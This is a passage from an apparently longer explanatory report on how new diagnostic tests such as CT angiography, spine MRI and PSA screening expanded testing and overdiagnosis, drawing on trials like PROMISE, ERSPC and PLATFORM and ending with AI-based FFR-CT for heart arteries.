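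Wiener, Schwartz and Woloshin (2011), in *Time Trends in Pulmonary Embolism in the United States*, asked whether the extra diagnoses saved lives. They compared 1993–1998 with 1998–2006, using discharge records from a 20% sample of hospitals and all American death certificates. If the extra clots were dangerous ones that doctors used to miss, treating them should have lowered the death rate in the whole population. If most were harmless, deaths would barely change.

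Diagnoses had been stable before CT angiography, then rose by 81%, from 62 to 112 per 100,000 adults a year. Deaths fell by 8% in the five years before the new test and by 3%, from 12.3 to 11.9 per 100,000, in the eight years after it. The share of diagnosed patients who died in hospital dropped from 12.1% to 7.8%. Better treatment could explain that drop, but so could doctors diagnosing many more mild cases without saving any more lives.

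Patients diagnosed with a clot are treated with blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding. Hospital records of bleeding in the gut or brain, or of a drop in platelets (the cells that help blood clot), rose among these patients from 3.1 to 5.3 per 100,000 adults. Wiener and colleagues calculated that even if CT caused the whole fall in deaths, doctors had diagnosed 128 extra patients for each death avoided. On the same assumption, their rates imply five or six extra complications per death avoided, counting only those in hospital. Patients usually took the drugs for months, and about 12% of those treated for three to six months had clinically significant bleeding.

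A comparison of earlier and later years cannot separate better detection from everything else that changed. Clots may have become more common, but Wiener and colleagues doubt it, partly because hospitals were giving more patients drugs to prevent clots, and partly because diagnoses nearly tripled in obstetric admissions, where the main risk factor is pregnancy itself. American hospitals can also earn more by listing more diagnoses, which may have increased the number recorded, but Wiener and colleagues think this effect is too small to explain a near doubling. Some of the new diagnoses were probably false positives, because in an earlier trial fewer than 60% of positive CTs were correct when the doctor had thought a clot unlikely.

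A randomised trial avoids most of these problems, because both groups are treated in the same hospitals in the same years. Anderson, Kahn and colleagues (2007) assigned 1,417 patients with a suspected clot to CT angiography or the older scan. Doctors diagnosed a clot in about 19% of the CT group and 14% of the other group, and the extra diagnoses did not appear to improve outcomes. CT therefore raises the number of diagnoses by itself, but by far less than 81%. Most of the rise in the national figures must have had other causes, and the most likely is that doctors were testing many more people.

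Small clots are not necessarily safe to ignore. *Integrated management of acute pulmonary embolism and the post-pulmonary embolism syndrome*, a recent review, describes 266 patients with clots only in the smallest visible branches of the lung arteries whose doctors withheld blood thinners. Within 90 days, 3.1% had another clot, more than the researchers had expected, and the rate was higher in those with several small clots. In 2011 Wiener and colleagues called for a trial to randomly assign stable patients with small clots to treatment or observation. One such trial stopped early because too few patients joined. Another, *Clinical Surveillance vs. Anticoagulation for Low-risk Patients With Isolated Subsegmental Pulmonary Embolism*, began in 2020 and was still recruiting in May 2026.

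Use of CT to look for lung clots did not reach American levels everywhere. *Computed Tomography Angiography for Detection of Pulmonary Embolism in Western Australia* reports that hospital use of the scan rose fivefold between 2003 and 2015, but only to 1.7 per 1,000 person-years, about the rate in the American systems in 2004. Admissions for clots rose from 3.8 to 5.2 per 10,000 while deaths stayed roughly constant, a pattern similar to the American one at a much lower level of testing.

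Between 2012 and 2014, five American specialist societies responded to the overuse by advising against scanning patients whom a checklist or blood test had put at low risk. Some hospitals added prompts to their ordering software, after which doctors followed the guidelines more closely but ordered no fewer scans. Wang and colleagues found that use was still growing by 3% to 4% a year between 2010 and 2016. Medicare planned to make doctors consult such software for advanced scans but abandoned the rule in 2024 without having penalised anyone under it. Patients with new diagnoses were closely monitored during months of drug treatment, with regular blood tests for those on warfarin, but few people were checking whether the treatment was needed.

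Many clots go undiagnosed. Wiener and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists found unsuspected clots in 4% of patients who had a chest CT with dye for another reason, and in 17% of those over 80. Software that checks every such scan for clots would also find unsuspected ones.

### Coronary CT and stress tests

When a patient has chest pain, the doctor may suspect narrowed heart arteries. A stress test looks for the effects of narrowing while exercise or a drug makes the heart work harder. It uses an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity), ultrasound or a radioactive tracer. Cardiac catheterisation shows the arteries directly but requires threading a tube into them, which carries a small risk of a heart attack or stroke. Coronary CT angiography shows them using a scan and an injection into a vein. Its advocates hoped it would spare people needless catheterisation.

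Patients had 38,171 coronary CT scans in 2006, when Medicare began paying for them, and 78,009 in 2008, according to *Coronary CT Angiography versus Stress Testing* (Socha, 2012). An analysis of Medicare claims from 2005 to 2008 followed 282,830 people aged 66 or over for 180 days after a heart test. Of those who had CT, 22.9% went on to have catheterisation, against 12.1% of those who had a nuclear stress test. The CT patients were also more than twice as likely to have an angioplasty (7.8% against 3.4%) or a bypass (3.7% against 1.3%), and their care cost about $4,200 more. Death rates were similar. Heart attacks were rare in both groups, but fewer CT patients were hospitalised with one (0.19% against 0.43%).

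Doctors had chosen which patients got which test, so the groups may have differed in ways that claims data don't record. The PROMISE trial, reported by Douglas, Hoffmann and colleagues (2015) in *Outcomes of Anatomical versus Functional Testing for Coronary Artery Disease*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 10,003 patients at 193 North American sites to coronary CT or a stress test. It followed them for a median of 25 months. All the patients had new symptoms, mostly chest pain, and their doctors already wanted a test.

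| Result in PROMISE | CT first | Stress test first |
|---|---|---|
| Test read as positive | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| Catheterisation within 90 days | 12.2% | 8.1% |
| Catheterisation that found no blockage | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Stent, angioplasty or bypass within 90 days | 6.2% | 3.2% |
| Death, heart attack, hospital stay for unstable angina or major complication | 3.3% | 3.0% |

CT reduced the number of catheterisations that found no blockage, as its advocates had hoped. But more patients in the CT group had catheterisation overall, and twice as many had a procedure to open or bypass an artery. The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. At 12 months, fewer patients in the CT group had died or had a heart attack, a result of borderline statistical significance, but there was no clear difference over the whole follow-up.

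Doctors also seem to have acted on the two tests differently. The CT group had 517 positive tests and 609 patients who went on to catheterisation, compared with 556 and 406 in the stress-test group. Perhaps doctors are more likely to follow up a picture of a narrowed artery than an abnormal tracing. The two groups were the same size, so the extra procedures didn't come from testing more people.

The patients were also healthier than predicted. A standard formula based on age, sex and symptoms put their average chance of a blocked artery at 53%, but only about one in nine tested positive, whichever test they had. Douglas and colleagues concluded that doctors need better ways of choosing whom to test.

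The SCOT-HEART trial in Scotland had a different design and a better result. Researchers gave half of 4,146 patients from chest pain clinics coronary CT on top of standard care, which usually included an exercise ECG. After five years, 2.3% of the CT group had died of coronary heart disease or had a heart attack, compared with 3.9% of the others. After ten years, the figures were 6.6% and 8.2%. Rates of catheterisation and of stents or bypasses were similar in the two groups at five years.

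Since the CT group didn't have more procedures, the most likely explanation is drug treatment. CT shows early deposits that don't yet block an artery and that a stress test can't detect, and more patients in the CT group started preventive drugs such as statins. But doctors and patients knew who had been scanned, which may have affected care in other ways, and the trial found no clear difference in deaths from all causes. PROMISE patients were followed for less time, and nearly half were already taking a statin when they joined, so the two trials are compatible. A scan may do more good when it leads to a cheap, fairly safe drug than when it leads to a stent.

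Neither trial can show how many more people get tested because of coronary CT, since both enrolled patients whose doctors had already decided to investigate. The Medicare claims give a better idea, but they cover only people who had some test. For the nine years between Medicare's first payments and the PROMISE results, payers bought the scan without knowing whether it helped patients more than a stress test. Newer software that estimates blood flow from the CT images is meant to reduce the added catheterisations.

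### MRI and back surgery

An MRI scan of the spine uses no radiation and usually no injected dye, so nearly all the harm comes from what doctors do with the result. That harm can be considerable, because many healthy backs look abnormal. Jensen, Brant-Zawadzki and colleagues (1994) scanned 98 people without back pain and found that about half had a bulging disc and 27% had a disc that protruded further.

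In a trial in the Seattle area, Jarvik and colleagues recruited 380 adults whose doctors had ordered an X-ray for back pain, and randomly assigned them to get either the X-ray or a rapid MRI. A year later the two groups had almost the same disability scores, 8.75 for X-ray and 9.34 for MRI, on a scale where higher is worse. Ten people in the MRI group had back surgery, compared with four in the X-ray group. Costs averaged $2,380 per person in the MRI group and $2,059 in the X-ray group. The differences in surgery and cost could each be due to chance in a trial of this size.

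Patients liked MRI better. Wellbery (2004), in *Rapid MRI or Radiography for Low Back Pain?*, reports that 74% of the MRI group felt reassured by their results, compared with 58% of the X-ray group. The X-ray group had about twice as many appointments for physical therapy, massage, acupuncture and similar care. Wellbery found it hard to recommend for or against MRI, since it neither improved symptoms nor clearly caused harm. But if the difference in operations is real, MRI moved some patients from physical therapy towards surgery without improving their symptoms.

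*Magnetic Resonance Imaging And Low Back Pain Care For Medicare Patients*, by Jacqueline Baras Shreibati and Laurence Baker, found that increases in the number of MRI machines in areas of the United States went with more back scans and more back surgery. The study covered 832,000 episodes of back pain, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging reports that 17.2% of patients in the quarter of areas with the most machines had a scan within a year, compared with 15.8% in the quarter with the fewest. The gap is small, and the link with surgery may not be entirely causal, because hospitals may buy machines where surgeons are already busy.

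The added patients had ordinary back pain, and most people with it get better without help. Guidelines advise waiting four to six weeks before a scan. Kim, Vail and colleagues (2019), in *Expenditures and Health Care Utilization Among Adults*, studied records of nearly 2.5 million Americans with new back or leg pain between 2008 and 2015 and found that many had scans sooner. The 1.2% who had surgery accounted for 29.3% of the group's costs over the year.

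Supervision fell mostly to the doctor who ordered the scan, and doctors vary widely in how readily they order one. *Variations in general practitioners’ referrals to low-value MRI examinations in Norway* compares how often family doctors refer patients for MRI scans of the head, lower back and knee that may be of little use. The 10% of doctors who referred most did so at three times the rate of the 10% who referred least. Doctors with shorter consultations and higher hourly fee income referred more.

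### Appendicitis

CT for suspected appendicitis is the best case for substitution. An inflamed appendix can burst, so surgeons used to operate on suspicion and accepted that some appendixes they removed would be healthy. At one Boston hospital in 1990, 1% of patients had a CT before the operation, and 23% of the removed appendixes turned out to be normal. By 2007, 97.5% had a CT and 1.7% of the removed appendixes were normal (Raja, Wright and colleagues, 2010).

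A single teaching hospital may do better than others, and the gain took longer to appear elsewhere. Flum, Morris and colleagues (2001) studied 63,707 appendix removals in Washington State between 1987 and 1998, as CT and ultrasound were spreading. About 15% of the patients didn't have appendicitis, and that share didn't fall over the period. But later results from the same state were better. Drake, Florence and colleagues (2012) looked at 19,327 operations from 2006 to 2011 and found a normal appendix in 4.5% of patients who had a scan first and 15.4% of those who didn't. Surgeons presumably skipped the scan most often when they felt sure of the diagnosis, which makes the gap more impressive.

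CT worked as a substitute here because many patients would otherwise have had an operation, which a negative scan let them avoid. With lung clots, most of the added patients would otherwise have had no test, so a negative scan did not spare them a procedure.

Testing still expanded in some areas. Pines (2009) found that the share of American emergency patients with abdominal pain who had a CT rose from about 10% in 2001 to 22% in 2005, with no rise in the share diagnosed with appendicitis, diverticulitis or gallbladder disease. Some mild appendicitis probably settles without treatment, so a sensitive scan may also lead to unnecessary surgery for a few people.

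Surgeons also had unusually good feedback. A pathologist examines nearly every removed appendix, so a hospital can count its mistakes, and Washington's hospitals shared their figures with one another. A doctor who prescribes blood thinners for a tiny lung clot gets no such report. If the patient does well, the treatment may have worked or the clot may have been harmless.

### Whole-body CT clinics

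Around 2000, American companies began selling CT scans of the whole torso, and sometimes the head, directly to people with no symptoms. Customers paid several hundred dollars or more, usually without a referral, hoping to catch cancer or heart disease early. Almost none of them would otherwise have had a test, so the scans expanded testing without replacing other tests.

Furtado, Aguirre and colleagues (2005) reviewed the scan reports of 1,192 customers of one such centre. Radiologists had noted at least one abnormality in 86% of them and recommended further tests for 37%. Nobody ran a trial to find out whether the scans helped customers live longer. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates scanners but not how doctors use them, warned the public that it knew of no evidence that the benefits outweighed the harms.

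The boom was over by early 2005, when the New York Times reported that clinics across the country had closed. Warnings had not ended it, but insurers refused to pay, clinics cut prices to compete, and too few customers would spend their own money. Lack of payment is less likely to limit opportunistic screening, because the patient or insurer has already paid for the scan. Companies now sell similar customers whole-body MRI, which avoids the radiation but still leads to follow-up.

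### Cancers caused by the scans

CT spares people catheters and operations, but its radiation carries a risk. In the health systems that Smith-Bindman and colleagues studied, the average yearly radiation dose from imaging rose from 1.2 millisieverts per member in 1996 to 2.3 in 2010. The millisievert is a unit that weights radiation by the harm it does to different organs. CT's share of the dose rose from 30% to 68% over the same period. By 2010, 1.4% of members were receiving more than 50 millisieverts a year, the legal limit for American radiation workers.

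Berrington de González and colleagues estimated in 2009 that the CT scans Americans had in 2007 would eventually cause about 29,000 cancers. The most recent major estimate, from *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging* (2025) by Smith-Bindman and colleagues, is about 103,000 cancers from 93 million examinations in 2023. They calculate that CT could come to account for about 5% of new cancer diagnoses each year if doses and use stay the same. Children face the highest risk per scan, but most of the projected cancers are in adults because adults have far more scans.

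Nobody can identify these cancers individually. Researchers project their number by applying risk models, based largely on survivors of the atomic bombs, to the doses patients receive. The projections assume that small doses carry a proportionally small risk, which critics dispute for doses as low as those from a single scan. The EPI-CT study provides direct evidence for young people. It followed nearly a million Europeans who had a CT before age 22, and its researchers estimated that for every 10,000 children scanned, one or two would develop a blood cancer caused by the radiation in the next 12 years.

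Taken at face value, the 2025 estimate implies roughly one cancer for every 900 CT examinations. That risk matters little to a patient with a suspected burst appendix. But among healthy people with a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the cancer being looked for, scanning might cause about as many cancers as it finds.

Doctors can limit their use of a test when they see it as dangerous. In 2008 radiology organisations began a campaign to reduce children's exposure to radiation. Smith-Bindman and colleagues found that CT use among children in Ontario fell by 5.3% a year from 2006 to 2016, while growth among American children slowed from 10.1% a year in the early 2000s to 0.8% in 2013–2016. MRI use, which involves no ionising radiation, followed much the same pattern in children as in adults.

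## How PSA testing spread before its value was known

Doctors cut back on scanning children because CT's radiation caused measurable harm. The blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) has no comparable harm. PSA is a protein made by both normal and cancerous prostate cells, and a laboratory can measure it cheaply, often in blood already drawn for a cholesterol check. A high level may be a sign of cancer, but other causes include a benign enlarged prostate and vigorous exercise (Neergaard, 2026, *New guideline urges routine prostate cancer screening for middle-aged men*).

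To check for cancer, a urologist takes samples of the prostate with a needle, usually ten or more. The biopsy is uncomfortable and can cause bleeding or infection. For most of the test's history, a man whose biopsy showed cancer usually went on to surgery or radiation. About one in five men who have the prostate removed develop long-term incontinence, and two in three develop long-term erectile dysfunction, according to *Screening for Prostate Cancer*, a 2018 statement from the US Preventive Services Task Force, the expert panel that grades preventive care.

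PSA testing is the closest precedent for opportunistic screening by software. In both cases the measurement is cheap and nearly harmless, someone has to choose the score that counts as positive, and almost all the harm comes from the tests and treatments that follow a positive result. One difference is that a doctor has to order a PSA test, if only by ticking a box on a laboratory form, whereas software can run on every scan.

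### From monitoring cancer to looking for it

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the PSA test in 1986 for monitoring men who already had prostate cancer. A level that rose after surgery suggested the cancer had come back. Doctors soon began ordering the test for healthy men, which the law allowed. In 1991 the urologist William Catalona and colleagues published a study of PSA as a screening test, and in 1994 the FDA approved it for detecting cancer in men aged 50 and over, alongside a physical examination.

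CancerNetwork's *Introduction of PSA Testing Leads to Dramatic Rise in Cancer Incidence* reports that new prostate cancer cases in the United States rose by about 12% a year after 1986 and peaked in 1992. Diagnoses typically peak and then partly fall when a test first reaches a population, because the first round of testing finds slow-growing cancers that have built up over many years, while later rounds find mainly new ones.

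Potosky and colleagues (1995) found that prostate cancer diagnoses among men aged 65 and over rose by 82% between 1986 and 1991, with the largest jumps in 1990 and 1991. Needle biopsies rose along with PSA testing. Over the same years, surgeons did fewer operations to relieve an enlarged prostate. These operations had often led to chance cancer diagnoses because pathologists examined the removed tissue. Potosky and colleagues therefore considered PSA testing the most likely explanation for the increase in diagnoses.

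*Prostate Cancer Diagnosis and Treatment After the Introduction of Prostate-Specific Antigen Screening* (Welch and Albertsen, 2009) estimates that from 1986 to 2005, American doctors diagnosed about 1.3 million more men with prostate cancer than they would have if diagnosis rates had stayed at their 1986 level. About 1 million of these additional men had treatment meant to cure the cancer.

Diagnosis rates grew fastest among younger men, who would live longest with any side effects. By 2005 the rate was almost twice its 1986 level for men in their sixties, 3.6 times for men in their fifties and seven times for men under 50. It had fallen by 44% for men aged 80 and over, presumably in part because doctors had diagnosed many of them earlier. Welch and Albertsen made the most generous assumption possible, that the extra diagnoses caused the whole fall in prostate cancer deaths over the period.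 Even then, doctors diagnosed more than 20 additional men for each one who benefited.

The American Cancer Society began recommending yearly PSA tests for men over 50 in the early 1990s, but the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) advised against routine screening in 1996, when no randomised trial had yet shown that it saved lives. USPSTF's *Prostate Cancer Screening* (1996) attributed the recent growth in diagnoses to early detection efforts. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying for yearly PSA tests in 2000, nine years before the first large trials reported results.

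### Three trials

The European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer (ERSPC) began in 1993. Its researchers randomly assigned about 162,000 men aged 55 to 69, in eight countries, to invitations for repeated PSA tests or to no invitation. According to *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era*, a 2026 review, the protocol called for a test every four years (every two in Sweden) and a biopsy for men with more than 3 nanograms of PSA per millilitre of blood.

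In 2009, after nine years, 8.2% of the men invited to screening had been diagnosed with prostate cancer, compared with 4.8% of the others. Universimed's *Long-Term Outcomes from a Landmark Prostate Cancer Screening Trial* reports 7 fewer prostate cancer deaths per 10,000 men at that point. Per 1,000 men, screening led to 34 more diagnoses and 0.7 fewer prostate cancer deaths.

The balance between deaths averted and extra diagnoses improved with time. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and Mansson, 2025) reported that after 23 years, prostate cancer deaths were 13% lower in the invited group, or 2.2 fewer per 1,000 men. Extra diagnoses had fallen to about 27 per 1,000, because some of the cancers that testing had found early were eventually diagnosed in the other group too. That was 12 extra diagnoses for each death averted, down from 18 at 16 years.

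Testing also led to many biopsies that found no cancer. The ASCO Post's *Extended ERSPC Analysis Demonstrates Long-Term Mortality Benefit of PSA Screening* reports that 28% of the men tested had a positive result at some point, 89% of those men accepted a biopsy, and 24% of the biopsies found cancer.

Monique Roobol, who led the 23-year analysis, told Urology Times that about half of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed, most of them low-risk (*ERSPC 23-year data reinforce need for risk-based PSA screening*, 2025). That is about six overdiagnosed men for every death averted. If all six had surgery, roughly one would have long-term incontinence and four would have long-term erectile dysfunction. Other estimates of overdiagnosis differ widely. In the Finnish part of the trial, excess diagnoses ranged from 4 to 26 per 1,000 men, depending on birth year and length of follow-up. *The Benefits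 and Harms of Screening for Prostate Cancer in Adults*, a 2026 systematic review, rates this evidence as very uncertain.

Sensible Medicine's *The PSA Screening Test and Humility*, written by a doctor who is sceptical of the test, points out that overall mortality in the two groups was identical. But a large share of men in this age range die within 23 years, so a difference of two deaths per 1,000 would be hard to tell from chance variation. The trial can't show whether screening lengthens lives on average.

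The American trial, PLCO (the Prostate, Lung, Colorectal and Ovarian Cancer Screening Trial), offered half of about 77,000 men a yearly PSA test for six years. After 13 years, slightly more men had died of prostate cancer in the screening group than in the control group, and for some time doctors took this as strong evidence against the test. But up to 90% of the control group had at least one PSA test during the study, and the control group reported more testing than the screening group did, according to *Is it time for Canada to revisit its approach to prostate cancer*. PLCO had therefore compared organised testing with the testing American doctors were already doing.

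In models cited by the same paper, which adjust for differences between the trials, the results of both trials are consistent with screening cutting prostate cancer deaths by about 30%. This is more than double the reduction European researchers observed at 23 years. Part of the gap is expected because the European figure includes invited men who were never screened and uninvited men who had the test anyway, but the models also depend on assumptions about how the cancer progresses.

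Researchers in Britain's CAP trial randomised 573 general practices, invited the men aged 50 to 69 at some of them to have a single PSA test, and followed about 415,000 men in all. Only about a third of the invited men had the test. Prostate cancer deaths did not differ between the groups at ten years. At 15 years, 0.69% of the invited men had died of the disease, compared with 0.78% of the others, a small but statistically significant difference.

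| Trial | Screening offered | Years of follow-up | Prostate cancer deaths averted per 1,000 men | Extra diagnoses per 1,000 men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERSPC | PSA test every two to four years | 9 | 0.7 | 34 |
| ERSPC | PSA test every two to four years | 23 | 2.2 | 27 |
| CAP | One PSA test | 15 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| PLCO | Yearly PSA test for six years | 13 | None | 11 |

CAP produced a small excess of diagnoses, but overdiagnosis depends heavily on age. *Evaluating the impact of age on prostate cancer overdiagnosis* combined the trial's results with death rates in England. If a PSA test finds a cancer in a man of 50, there is a 16% chance that it would otherwise have stayed undetected for the next 15 years. The chance rises to 32% at 70 and 58% at 80, because older men are more likely to die of something else first. Doctors who add the test to any blood sample, whatever the patient's age, will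 overdiagnose far more men than CAP did.

### Why prostate cancer deaths fell

The American death rate from prostate cancer rose by more than 20% between 1973 and 1991, then fell by about half over the next two decades. Defenders of PSA testing credit it with much of the decline. Etzioni and colleagues (2008) used two models of the disease to estimate how much of the fall earlier detection could explain, and got 45% from one and 70% from the other.

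Sceptics reply that deaths began to fall within a few years of the test's spread, whereas in the European trial the benefit took most of a decade to appear. Treatment was also improving, particularly through combining hormone drugs with radiation, and deaths fell in Britain, where PSA testing was much less common. The European trial is good evidence that testing had some effect, but it is less clear that testing explains as much as 70% of the fall, because that share depends on the models' assumptions about how far each cancer would have progressed.

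The other main evidence comes from what happened when testing declined. In 2008 the Task Force advised against screening men aged 75 and over. In 2011 a Cochrane review that pooled five trials found no significant reduction in prostate cancer deaths. *The evolving role of PSA in prostate cancer screening* notes that only the European trial showed a benefit. In 2012 the Task Force advised against PSA screening for men of any age.

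Doctors responded, and the share of American men over 50 who had a PSA test in the previous year fell from about 38% in 2010 to 31% in 2013. *Prostate Cancer Statistics* (2026), from Catalona's newsletter, reports that the rate of new prostate cancer diagnoses dropped by almost 40% between 2007 and 2014 because doctors were finding fewer cancers that hadn't spread. Since 2014 diagnoses have risen again, most steeply for advanced disease, and the long fall in the death rate has slowed to less than 1% a year.

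In its *Call to Reform USPSTF*, the patient group ZERO Prostate Cancer blames the 2008 and 2012 advice for late diagnoses, especially among Black men, who have the highest risk of aggressive disease. A fall in early diagnoses is weak evidence of harm, since less testing finds fewer harmless cancers as well as fewer dangerous ones. The rise in advanced disease is stronger evidence. Newer scans that detect smaller deposits of cancer may account for some of that rise, but it began before those scans were common.

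The Task Force partly reversed itself. *Prostate Cancer Screening Recommendations* (Mathur, 2017) describes a draft that encouraged doctors to discuss the test's benefits and harms with men aged 55 to 69. In the final version in 2018, the Task Force left the decision to those men and their doctors, but told doctors not to screen men who expressed no preference for it. It still advised against screening from age 70. The trial evidence had changed little since 2012, and the main change was in what happened to men after a diagnosis.

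### Watching the cancer

Active surveillance of a low-risk prostate cancer consists of regular PSA tests, scans and repeat biopsies. The main evidence that it is safe comes from ProtecT, a British trial that randomly assigned 1,643 men to monitoring, surgery or radiation after PSA testing had found their cancers. After 15 years, about 3% had died of prostate cancer, with no significant difference between the groups. Lin (2023), in *Task Force to Revisit Prostate Cancer Screening Recommendations*, cites the lack of a mortality benefit from immediate treatment among the developments since 2018.

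However, the cancer spread in 9.4% of the monitored men, about twice the rate in the other two groups, though doctors would now monitor such men more intensively. By 15 years, 61% of the monitored men had had surgery or radiation, but many of them had gained years without the side effects.

American doctors were slow to adopt surveillance but now use it widely. In a national urology registry, the share of men with low-risk cancer who chose it rose from about 27% in 2014 to 60% in 2021. The other two in five still had immediate treatment, and surveillance does not reduce the number of men who are overdiagnosed.

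### MRI before biopsy

MRI can reduce overdiagnosis. In the older approach, urologists couldn't see the tumour, so they sampled standard positions across the prostate, which often picked up tiny harmless cancers. If men have an MRI first, those whose scans look normal can skip the biopsy, and the urologist can aim the needle at suspicious spots in the others. AI can now help read these scans.

The Swedish trial STHLM3-MRI randomly assigned men aged 50 to 74 with a raised PSA level to have either a standard biopsy or an MRI scan, with a biopsy only if the scan was suspicious. About half as many men had a biopsy in the MRI group as in the standard group. According to *Artificial intelligence and magnetic resonance imaging may not make cancer screening better* (Powell, Kim and Haslam, 2022), doctors found a clinically significant cancer, one whose cells looked abnormal enough to suggest a threat,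 in 21% of the MRI group and 18% of the standard group. They found an insignificant cancer in 4% of the MRI group and 12% of the standard group.

Researchers in Gothenburg, one of the centres in the European trial, have also been working on ways to avoid needless diagnoses, according to the University of Gothenburg's *PSA screening reduces prostate cancer mortality in long-term European study*. Their Göteborg-2 trial began with a PSA test for men aged 50 to 60 from the general population. When doctors sampled only the spots that looked suspicious on MRI, they found insignificant cancers in about 6 of every 1,000 men. When they also took standard samples from every man with a raised PSA level, they found them in 12. But sampling only the suspicious spots missed a few significant cancers, finding them in about 9 men per 1,000 instead of 11.

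Both trials measured success by the type of cancer found. Powell and colleagues object that this can't show whether patients are better off, because doctors can't tell from a cancer's appearance under the microscope whether early treatment would change its course. Every grade includes cancers that would never cause harm, cancers that have already spread by the time anyone finds them, and cancers in between, which are the only ones screening helps with.

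Powell and colleagues also argue that MRI changes what a grade means. A targeted biopsy is more likely to hit the worst part of a tumour, so it can give the same cancer a higher grade than a standard biopsy would. Doctors learned how dangerous each grade was from standard biopsies, and if they apply that knowledge to targeted ones, they may overtreat some men. Powell and colleagues want a trial that measures deaths and includes an unscreened group. Their objection limits what the Swedish results can prove about lives saved, but the drop in biopsies still spared men an uncomfortable procedure.

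MRI, the safer follow-up to a PSA test, came into use about two decades after the test and spread more slowly. Soerensen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the share of American patients who had an MRI before a prostate biopsy rose from 0.5% in 2007 to 35.5% in 2022. Sperling Medical Group's *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, which quotes their figures, adds that use was lower in rural areas (28.3%) than in cities (36.1%) and that some patients wait months for a scan.

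### The split of 2026

Better follow-up after a PSA test has helped change the advice about the test itself. In November 2026 the American Cancer Society (2026) recommended a PSA test every two years for men aged 50 to 69 at average risk, and every year from age 45 for Black men and men with a strong family history. For nearly 30 years it had only advised men to discuss the test with a doctor. It cited stronger evidence that screening reduces deaths and better ways to avoid unnecessary biopsies and treatment, including repeat PSA tests, MRI and active surveillance.

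British advisers looked at much of the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. The UK has about 55,000 new cases of prostate cancer and 12,000 deaths from it each year (UK NSC, 2025). In its final advice to ministers, the UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC, 2026) recommended screening only men aged 45 to 61 who have both a harmful variant of the BRCA2 gene and a family history of certain cancers. It concluded that screening all men would probably do more harm than good and that the balance for Black men was uncertain. The government accepted the advice in June, and Cancer Research UK expects the programme to begin in England in 2027 (*UK NSC recommends prostate cancer screening for men*, 2026).

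Both bodies relied on modelling. Much of their disagreement is about how to weigh incontinence and impotence in many men against death in a few, and part is about what follow-up men will actually get. The American Cancer Society's case is strongest if doctors repeat high results, scan before they biopsy and monitor low-risk cancers. In The Cancer Letter, a trade publication, Otis Brawley and Ian Schonman of Johns Hopkins University warn that many people will take in the recommendation but not its limits. The subtitle of The Cancer Letter's *ACS strengthens recommendation for prostate cancer screening* (2026) makes the point more bluntly. The history of PSA testing supports their worry, since doctors adopted the test much faster than any of the safeguards.

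Biopsies could rise even if every doctor followed the new advice. By the break-even rule, if MRI halves the number of biopsies per raised PSA result, total biopsies fall only if the number of men with raised results less than doubles. The American Cancer Society is asking doctors to test more men because the follow-up has become safer, as the theory of the testing threshold predicts.

The Task Force's position matters more for payment, because most American insurers must cover any service it grades A or B at no charge to the patient. In 2018 it gave PSA testing a C. It began updating that advice in 2023. After a year and a half of cancelled meetings and dismissals, it met again in November 2026, but AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) doesn't list prostate cancer among the recommendations the Task Force took up.

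Better evidence may come from TRANSFORM, a British trial that compares several ways of screening and could recruit up to 300,000 men. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, the charity Prostate Cancer UK, which has put £42 million into the trial, points out that the European results predate both MRI before biopsy and the wide use of surveillance. In August 2026 UK NSC (2026) said that researchers would keep its screening model open for three more years to add new findings. Men over 50 in Britain can already ask their family doctor for a PSA test, and the more men in TRANSFORM's comparison group who do so, the less the trial can show. This is a milder form of the problem that spoiled PLCO.

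## Trials in which AI stands in for a riskier or scarcer test

The cheap PSA test spread about two decades before MRI began sparing men biopsies. By contrast, software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries was meant from the start to spare patients a catheter. Several trials and an English study of 90,553 people have compared care with and without it. The results are among the strongest evidence that AI can reduce risky testing, although the size of the reduction depends heavily on what doctors would have done otherwise.

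### Blood flow without the catheter

A coronary CT shows where an artery narrows but not whether the narrowing deprives the heart muscle of blood. That may be one reason why the CT group in PROMISE had more catheterisations than the stress-test group. To find out, a cardiologist can pass a wire with a pressure sensor through a catheter and beyond the narrowing, then give a drug that maximises blood flow. The fractional flow reserve, or FFR, is the pressure beyond the narrowing divided by the pressure before it. A value of 1 means that the narrowing does not reduce the pressure. Cardiologists usually read 0.80 or less as a sign that the narrowing limits flow enough to cause symptoms.

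FFR-CT estimates the same ratio from the scan. The hospital sends the images to HeartFlow, the Californian company that sells the test. Software trained on many examples traces the artery walls and builds a three-dimensional model. A simulation then solves the equations of fluid flow inside the model, imitating the effect of the drug. Doctors usually look at the value 2 centimetres past the narrowing. AI does only the tracing, but a blurred scan can cause errors in every later step. In the FORECAST trial, HeartFlow could not analyse 39 of the 259 scans that doctors sent.

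*PLATFORM at 90 days* (Kharabish and ElGuindy, 2016) cites a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 79% for CT-based FFR, measured against the pressure wire. A 2025 review, *Clinical Impact of CT-Based FFR in Everyday Cardiology*, reports that the software's result matched the wire's in about 82% of arteries overall, but in only 46% when the software's value was between 0.70 and 0.80. Values in that range count as positive, so the wire confirmed fewer than half of the borderline positives.

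### Fewer catheterisations, and fewer that find nothing

*Clinical outcomes of fractional flow reserve by computed tomographic angiography-guided diagnostic strategies* (2015) describes PLATFORM, the earliest study and the one with the largest effect. It enrolled 584 people with new chest pain, 380 of whom already had a catheterisation planned. Without randomising the 380, the researchers gave 193 a CT with FFR-CT first and the other 187 usual care. Doctors cancelled 61% of the planned catheterisations in the FFR-CT group. In that group, 12% had a catheterisation that found no blockage, compared with 73% under usual care. HeartFlow paid for the study.

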